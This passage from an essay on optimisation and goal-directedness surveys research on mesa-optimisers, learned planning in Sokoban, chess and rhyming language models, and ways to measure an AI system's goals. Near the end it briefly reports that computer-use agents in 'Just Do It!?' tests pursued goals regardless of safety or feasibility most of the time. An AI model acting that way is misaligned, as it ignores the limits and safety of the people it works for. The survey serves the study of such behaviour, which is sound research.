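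Wentworth then found a counterexample, with help from a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. Suppose you can send a message of a million bits, but it gets through only if you also enter a random 50-bit password. If you have to guess the password, your chance of getting it right is about one in $10^{15}$, so you can expect to send about a billionth of a bit. If you observe the password first, you can send all million bits, so 50 bits of observation make a million bits of optimisation possible.

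Observing even one bit can make any number of bits of optimisation possible. If a one-bit password let you send a million bits, you could guess it half the time and send about half a million bits on average, so learning it would gain you the other half million. Wentworth suspected that the general limit was roughly a doubling for each bit observed, but noticed that this couldn't be the whole rule, because looking at the switch raises the figure from 0 to 1, and doubling 0 gives 0. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023) accepts that the number is unlimited, but argues that this happens only where the world is already arranged like a lock, and asks whether such arrangements could arise by themselves.

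The password lets you choose among an enormous number of outcomes. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which limits how much uncertainty you can remove from one system, not how many outcomes you can choose from.

A one-for-one limit also returns if you have a single fixed target and count doublings of your chance of hitting it, since each bit of information can add at most one doubling. Suppose you could see one of $2^k$ possible readings, which is $k$ bits. Without looking, you could guess the reading at random and act as if you had seen it. Your guess would be right with probability $1/2^k$, so looking can't multiply your best chance of success by more than $2^k$. If your only goal is to get past the 50-bit password, each bit of it you learn doubles your chance.

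## Networks that solve puzzles and write rhymes: planning that training produced

A chess program searches because its programmers wrote a search procedure. A neural network gets its abilities from training, which adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well. Nobody specifies how the network should arrive at those outputs, but training may produce a network that plans if planning helps it score well.

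*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser by this definition because it searches through possible weights. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*, and one of their main questions is what its objective will be.

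The 2019 definition is about what goes on inside a system, whereas Yudkowsky's and Flint's are about where the world ends up. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser under this definition because it doesn't search for anything, though the person who searched through possible designs for it was. A robot that searches thoroughly for routes on a badly wrong map does count, even if it never reaches its destination. The definition also suits Filan's purpose, since one could in principle apply it to a network before letting it act. In practice, it takes a lot of work to find out whether any of a network's weights carry out a search.

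### Telling a plan from a rule of thumb

The main rival explanation for a network's success is that it has learned very many heuristics, or rules of thumb. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to play them from the shape they make on the board, without working out what happens next. Enough rules like this might produce very strong play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, cite work in which networks did arithmetic by combining many heuristics instead of using a general method.

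Researchers often look for a plan by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while running. If a probe can predict a move the network will make ten steps later, the activations contain information about that move, but the network may not be using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although the task needs no planning.

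Changing the activations that seem to hold the plan is more informative. If the network plans, overwriting its record of a later move should make it change its earlier moves to suit the new one. If it chooses each move by rules about the current position, the change should have no particular effect on what it does now. A planner should also do better with extra computing time and cope with situations unlike those it trained on. A clever set of heuristics might pass any one of these tests, so researchers usually combine them.

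### Pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the planning problems Bylander studied.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban very well. They trained it by *model-free* reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It solved more levels when it saw the opening position several times before having to move, and Guez's group took this as a sign of planning.

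In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this kind. They counted it as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction, and trained other probes to do the same for the player's own steps. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board itself. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

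The arrows also changed while the network was computing, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels they first traced a direct but blocked route, then a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues kept the network from moving for five steps, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to its activations at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random patterns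 of similar size.

| Success rate (per cent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned patterns | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, learned patterns | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

In the examples shown, the edit also changed the rest of the plan, and arrows appeared along the entire long route. Rules about the current position don't easily explain this. However, the levels were specially designed, and the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from examples rather than measurements.

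Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels instead. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps in advance. When they edited the direction of a push, the network followed the edit about 49 per cent of the time. It tended not to follow edits that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to about 82 per cent. Editing the player's own steps worked only 7 per cent of the time, so the plan seems to consist mostly of what will happen to the boxes.

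The researchers also explained why the network sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although each step slightly reduces its reward. If the circles give it time to compute, waiting should serve the same purpose. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with waits of the same length. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the network then made the same moves as it had after circling, for 30 steps or more.

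The extra time prevents hasty mistakes. Six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. On the levels it solved only with this extra time, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network was searching in the strict sense of producing several plans, predicting how good each is and picking the best. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations. The levels that needed more waiting also weren't those on which A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions. They said they had low confidence in this conclusion.

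*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, explained much of how the network builds its plan. The network stores the plan in its memory, which contains 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers counted 59 channels that hold parts of paths. Erasing what these remembered from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 of the path channels at random cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't only because there are more path channels.

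The network builds a path in the following way:

1. Some weights detect boxes and targets, and put high numbers on the squares next to them.
2. Other weights copy a high number to the next square along, so a path grows forward from a box or backward from a target. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights copy these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
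4. Where two routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, only one route soon remained active, but when they removed the weights connecting the two channels, both stayed active.

The same few rules operate on every square, which is strong evidence against a store of memorised positions. The network had trained only on boards ten squares wide, but it solved a level 40 squares wide when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. They also found the same main parts in four other networks they had trained separately.

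The researchers concluded that the network is a mesa-optimiser. They argued that the numbers in the path channels serve as its objective, because they indicate how good each move is from each square. But the numbers don't reflect the length of a route, although every step reduced the reward in training. The network favours short routes because they usually join up first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. It builds competing routes and acts on the winner, so it seems fair to say that it plans. It is less clear that it meets the 2019 definition, since its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the computation and not from an explicit score.

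### Looking ahead in chess

In competitive games, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a network with a programmed search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, because simple rules are less likely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and a white rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should compute something about h4 before it outputs the knight move.

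The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this. They changed a position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that the original best move was no longer best. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most sensitive unrelated square, the average effect was equivalent to a cut from 50 to only about 37 per cent. The researchers had picked changes that barely affected the weaker network, so the changes were less likely to be disrupting simple heuristics.

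The network could still be using a rule of thumb that marks h4 as a good square for a rook, without computing what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues therefore examined the links that pass information between squares, some of which follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Of these, they cut the ones that carry information about what the piece could do after the third move. In 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. They also found a single link from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting it to zero had an effect of the same size in over 10 per cent of puzzles, far more than doing so to the 4,095 other links in the same part of the network.

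These results are hard to explain unless the network works out some consequences of later moves. They apply to puzzles chosen because they seemed to need looking ahead, and the researchers didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether a chess network compares alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it were comparing them. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and faint signs of look-ahead to the seventh. But the results varied a great deal with the pattern of moves, and which links mattered most depended partly on whether checkmate was near.

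Cruz concluded that it is uncertain whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may not be completely distinct. A network that has learned "give up the knight, let the pawn take it, then mate with the rook" as a single pattern has memorised a short plan. Finding how the network puts together a sequence of moves it could not have learned whole would make it easier to tell them apart, and researchers have partly done this for Sokoban.

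Look-ahead and heuristics can also compete within one network. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that Leela's network favours after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network found the right move partway through and then abandoned it. In 87 per cent of these the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead was still working, since probes could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles the network solved.

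Late in the computation, the network gives more weight to safety. When the researchers edited its activations to make it less concerned about the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions had appeared at an earlier layer and then been abandoned. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles whose solution had never appeared at any layer, so the edit must do more than restore abandoned answers. A network can evidently look ahead to a checkmate and then play something safer, so finding a search inside a system is not enough to predict what the system will do.

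### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. To write the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or choose the rhyme first and write toward it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned at least some of its rhymes, though its researchers had expected Claude to improvise.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activation that stand for particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit. They also inserted a feature for "rabbit"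 or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems. In 70 per cent of cases the next line ended with the corresponding word, usually in a sentence where it made sense.

Inserting the feature at other points had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some features.

Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on this experiment, with two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word, which they call *forward planning*. The same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that prepare for the future one, which they call *backward planning*. They tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

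The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that will write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest correctly wrote "an" over 80 per cent of the time. Suppressing the largest model's features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening these features in models that had failed made "an" more likely. The models also had features for the answer when choosing between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog". Treating the phrase as a single unit could explain the "an accountant" result, but is a less plausible explanation here.

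Couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, and inserting a new rhyme sound at the end of the first line made it use that sound about 40 per cent of the time, so it was planning forward. But when the researchers removed the last word and asked for the new rhyme again, the line written under the intervention led into that rhyme no better than the original line did. The model mostly seemed to write without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, its activations for "close to the end of a line" caused it to retrieve the sound it needed from the first line.

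In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvises on the poem task where Haiku plans. On programming problems, Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvising, sometimes from one word to the next. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) found that inserting a rhyme at the line break worked on a larger Gemma model but not on a Llama model from Meta.

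Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that probes can be misleading about whether a model plans its rhymes. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations at that point with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. At the layer where this worked best, Gemma-3-27B used the other poem's rhyme 63 per cent of the time, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems and could plausibly be between 48 and 78 per cent. The replacement had almost no effect on the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

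Ma and Rui's test shows where a model gets its rhyme, but not necessarily whether it plans. A model could choose "night" while reading the end of the first line, store the choice there and still choose words that lead up to it. Ruling this out requires checking whether the words before the rhyme also change, as Anthropic did and as Hanna and Ameisen did.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models plan only once they have used up easier ways to improve. In the first stage of training, a model predicts each word of a text someone else wrote. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, so poor preparation leads to only one wrong prediction. A model trained on its own writing has to continue from its badly prepared sentences, which may push it harder toward planning. The results show that language models can plan in this way. But the models in these experiments are much weaker than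 the best ones of late 2026, so the results don't show how much current models plan.

### What a capable agent must know

These experiments each examined a few networks. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, takes a more general approach by proving that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The theorem covers environments in which the agent can see the complete state and the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal in a large and varied set, it must satisfy

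$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

where $\delta$ sets how far it may fall short. If the set includes goals that take many steps, one can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The proof gives a procedure for doing so.

An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and we ask an agent to press one of two buttons and then pull the lever 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds when the door opens at most $k$ times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds when the door opens more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 29, the right button gives a 53.8 per cent chance of success and the left gives 46.2. When $k$ is 30, the left gives 54.9 and the right 45.1. An agent that always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance must press right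 in the first case and left in the second. By varying $k$ and seeing where the agent switches buttons, we can learn without pulling the lever that it opens the door about 30 per cent of the time.

If the agent could pull the lever only once, its choice would show only that the door is more likely to stay shut than to open. An agent that is good only at very short goals therefore doesn't need to know much about probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that is good at one long task and bad at the rest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything.

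An agent with a world model is planning only if it uses the model's predictions to compare courses of action. Suppose somebody works out the right button for every lever and every $k$, and writes the answers in a table. A device that looks up the answers would meet the theorem's conditions, and we could recover the lever's probabilities from its choices, but it wouldn't predict or compare anything. For a wide enough range of goals the table would be impossibly large, so a real agent that met the conditions would probably produce its answers in some more compact way, though the theorem doesn't show how.

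One still has to look inside a network and intervene to find out whether it plans. The Sokoban network has only a partial world model, which mainly covers where a move leads and which squares are blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues know that it plans with this partial model because they traced how its weights extend a path and changed its behaviour by altering those weights.

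## A drive to the airport and a block-stacking test: inferring goals from behaviour

People usually have to infer what others are trying to do without looking inside their heads. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction, you can't tell whether your friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. But even before getting into the car, you can predict that you will reach the airport, without knowing where you are starting from.

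As with Deep Blue, the result is easier to predict than the steps. To predict that you will reach the airport, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city. You don't need to know the streets yourself.

Beliefs about skill work in a similar way. Suppose the chess champion Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster while a weak player tries to guess each move. The weak player will guess whatever move looks best, whichever man is playing. Believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change those guesses, but it makes the weak player more confident that Kasparov will win.

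A reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that made gravity intelligent. Another replied that you can predict where the ball will end up from the chances of each bounce, without supposing that anything is aiming for the hole. But if you combined your guesses about your friend's turns in the same way, you would conclude that the car might end up almost anywhere. A third reader thought the drive no stranger than a thermostat. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are there. When the result stays the same while the actions vary, something is probably choosing the actions to produce that result.

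### A shorter message

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed a test for whether to attribute a goal to a system. Suppose you send someone a message that describes what the system does. If you begin by stating what the system wants and how good it is at getting it, the whole message should be shorter. If it isn't, you gain nothing by supposing that the system has a goal.

Suppose, with invented figures, that your friend chooses 20 times between left, right and straight on. Listing the choices takes $20 \times \log_2 3$, or about 31.7 bits. If the streets form a grid and the airport is ten blocks east and ten blocks north, there are 184,756 shortest routes. Telling someone which of these your friend will take needs only 17.5 bits, provided they know it will be one of them. Naming the airport as one of 1,000 possible destinations takes about 10 bits, so the whole message takes 27.5 bits, about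 4 fewer than listing the choices.

That isn't much, and describing how good a driver your friend is would use up some of it. But after ten such trips, listing every turn takes 317 bits, while naming the airport once and then listing the routes takes about 185. If your friend were driving around at random, you could still name the place where each drive ended, but on average this would use at least as many bits as it saved.

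In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) had already treated talk of beliefs and desires as a method of prediction. He described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, you use its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume it will work as its maker intended, so you can expect an alarm clock to ring on time without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

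Dennett thought the intentional stance worked for people almost all the time, and often for spiders, clams and chess computers. He mentioned an electrician who worked out how to protect a water pump by supposing that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground. Yudkowsky would presumably exclude lightning, as he excluded the falling egg, because physics describes it better. Dennett also went further than Yudkowsky by concluding that any system the strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs.

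In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone can produce that description. He printed pictures of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Describing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but stating the rule takes far fewer. If random errors spoil some of the dots, you can state the rule and list the exceptions. An efficient list takes about 730 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, so the rule still helps, but it takes 900 bits when half are wrong.

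A real pattern can leave a lot unpredictable. Dennett estimated that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90 per cent of an opponent's legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, that leaves three, so each move takes about 3.3 fewer bits to specify.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

In response to *Optimization*, Robin Hanson objected that any behaviour fits some preference. A driver who circles the block three times and stops outside a bakery may have wanted to do exactly that.

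Yudkowsky requires that a preference help with prediction, and he can also appeal to the message test, which penalises goals tailored to the behaviour they explain. "Wants to make exactly these 20 turns" takes 31.7 bits to state, so it saves nothing over listing the turns. Yudkowsky added that most things we usefully describe as optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, so we can test a goal inferred from early behaviour against later behaviour. Things of the same kind, such as people, also tend to want similar things. He thought that expecting preferences to be stable would be enough even for aliens or evolution.

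Hanson himself had remarked that the problem causes little trouble in practice. Another reader was more concerned, because people base their ideas of what an intelligent being would want on their own preferences. That concern is fair for unfamiliar systems, since a goal that is simple for the system may need a long description in human terms, and an observer who has seen only a little behaviour may reject it for that reason. With more observations, the length of the description matters less.

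Abram Demski found a different problem with the baseline. To score the drive in bits, you need the probability of reaching the airport without any optimising, and the natural choice is to imagine your friend turning at random. The car would then reach the airport within 20 blocks about once in 18,900 drives, so the real drive scores 14.2 bits. But you actually expect to arrive, even though you can't guess any single turn, because you think your friend is a competent driver who is taking you there. If you give arrival a 95 per cent chance and use that belief as the baseline, the drive scores less than 0.1 bits.

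To get the larger figure, you have to forget that your friend has a goal while remembering everything else about the car and the city. Demski suspected that any general procedure would need a way to detect agents, since you have to pick out the agent before you can forget it. He concluded that the measure is useful for checking an agent you have already found, but not for finding one.

That seems right. It matters little for a driver, whom anyone can pick out, but more for a large piece of software in which nobody knows which part, if any, is pursuing a goal. The message test doesn't require a world without the agent, but the sender still has to say which part of the world has the goal.

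Complete knowledge also seemed to be a problem for the robot that tidies a room, because someone who knew everything about the robot would not be surprised when it succeeded. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised this and compared it to defining an atom by how much better you can predict the world if you suppose an atom is there. Alex Altair replied that the score measures how much optimisation is happening, as length measures an object, and isn't meant as a definition.

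The message test avoids this objection because knowledge takes up space in the message. A complete description of your friend's brain might let you predict every turn, but it would be vastly longer than the name of the airport. The objection does hold for very simple systems. A thermostat's full instructions are to turn the heating on below 20°C and off above it, which is about as short as stating a goal, so you can describe the thermostat either way.

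In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett imagines observers with no such limits, Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that they would still be missing something objective, the patterns people use to predict each other, so whether people have beliefs doesn't depend on the limitations of whoever is watching. In the case of the drive, the Martians would know every turn, but they might not notice that thousands of other routes led to the same place, and that your friend would have taken one of those if a road had been closed.

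### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They measure a system's *goal-directedness* by how well you can predict its choices by supposing that it optimises a given utility function. In their simplest example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

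To predict the mouse, we need a model of something that wants cheese but makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues assume that its choices are as random as they could be for something that does that well on average. This is the *maximum entropy* in the name of their measure. For a single choice, it gives each option $d$ a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta u(d)}$$

where $u(d)$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ stands for skill. When $\beta$ is zero the mouse chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets the cheese more reliably. We pick the $\beta$ that predicts the mouse best, then subtract the score of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely:

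$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

The sum covers every decision $D$. The number of options in $D$ is $n_D$, and $\pi_\beta(D)$ is the probability the model assigns to the option the system took. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the system actually does.

For the mouse, the best $\beta$ is about 0.69, which gives the side with the cheese a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, its goal-directedness is

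$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln\tfrac12 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. In bits, the three scores are 0.28, 1 and 0. Each is the number of bits per choice that you save in describing the mouse's behaviour if you know its goal and skill, not counting the bits needed to state them. If only arriving within 20 blocks counts, the drive to the airport scores 14.2 bits, the same as with Yudkowsky's measure.

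Changing the zero or the unit of the utilities doesn't affect the score, and no system can score above zero for something it can't influence. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

When nobody knows the goal, one can try a range of utility functions and take the highest score. Hanson's worry then returns, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on selected features of the world, such as where the mouse ends up. They see little point in scoring a language model by the text it outputs. But if the selection omits a feature that the system's goal depends on, the score will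 be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the measure as showing how much evidence of a goal the selected features provide.

They tested it on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it toward the edge. The more often the agent acted at random, the lower it scored. When they enlarged the goal region, the agent's score for that goal fell even though it was still acting optimally, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of aiming for it. Its score for the goal that best fit its behaviour stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those, and an observer who trusted the highest score would have inferred too narrow a goal.

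An observer can also mistake a means for an end. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a distant result only through a nearer one, it will be at least as goal-directed toward the nearer result. If your friend's driving can affect whether you catch your flight only by changing when you reach the terminal, your friend will seem at least as intent on your arrival time as on your catching the flight. An observer can therefore detect a goal early, but can't tell from this what the system's final goal is.

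### Stacking blocks

A mouse that goes the wrong way one time in five may not want the cheese very much, or it may want it badly and have poor eyesight. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a goal it is given. Their score is

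$$\frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $R$ is an average result. A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

The researchers gave each model three, four or five imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and set four tasks:

- *Information gathering*: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the readings typically vary by about 10 per cent.
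- *Cognitive effort*: use the blocks' stated heights to divide them into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: build those two towers one move at a time. One move in five goes wrong at random, and distracting passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- *Combined*: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To find out what a model could do, they tested it on each step separately. For instance, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it thought were tallest.

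With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough that it could average 17, but it averages 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to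 work out which towers to build.

Conversation length was not the main reason for these results. Models often do worse in long conversations, so the researchers checked by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better at information gathering when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

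The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, that order also mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that had fallen down. The score therefore seems to reflect something more stable than the quirks of one puzzle, at least among block puzzles.

The measure's weak point is its estimate of ability. If a model is also careless when it has only one height to estimate, it will look less able than it is, and its score will be too high. A low score is also hard to interpret, because developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and it might put those goals ahead of the tower. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure only the pursuit of the goal in the instructions.

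In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, could find its way to a goal square on a grid. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward the key.

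Getting keys may be one of the model's goals, or the model may have learned that keys in puzzles usually open something. Its behaviour in these grids doesn't show which explanation is right. Arghal and colleagues also extracted a rough map of the grid from the model's activations and found its moves broadly consistent with that map. Some of its wrong moves may therefore have been sensible given a faulty map, and comparing its moves with the best ones wouldn't reveal this.

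*Just Do It!?* (2025) reports what looks like the opposite fault in AI agents that operate computers. In tests designed to provoke this fault, the agents pursued their goal regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability 80.8 per cent of the time on average. Smaller models did so too, but often lacked the skill to finish. This needn't conflict with the block-stacking results, because a model can persist with a task without doing it carefully. Gemini 1.5 Pro also continued when it should have checked. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026.

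### Is there anything to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen, argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score shows only how well a system fits the model someone chose to describe it.

In some of their examples, behaviour reveals nothing about goals. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese may move just like one wandering about. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every mouse appears to have sought the black hole and reached it. The formula from MacDermott and colleagues gives zero in both cases, because no value of $\beta$ predicts the mouse's behaviour better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that without cheese, every behaviour gets this score. That seems right, since watching a mouse can provide evidence about whether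 it wants cheese only if there is cheese in the grid.

Their questions about exactly what the mouse wants are harder to answer. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. An experimenter could test many such possibilities, for instance by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but could never test them all. The message test helps a little, because "wants cheese" is shorter than "wants cheese except on Tuesdays". It doesn't help when several goals fit everything the mouse has done and their descriptions are about equally short.

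Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This shows that a score may be impossible to compute in practice, but it doesn't show that no score exists. For example, there is a definite answer to whether White wins a perfect game of chess, even though nobody can compute it.

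They doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and found that another classifier couldn't tell from the weights which task a network had learned. They take this to show that very different weights can serve the same goal. But the classifier was given only the weights, not what the networks computed while running, and none of the networks had to act over time. In the Sokoban network, researchers did find the plan in the activations, and editing the plan changed the network's route.

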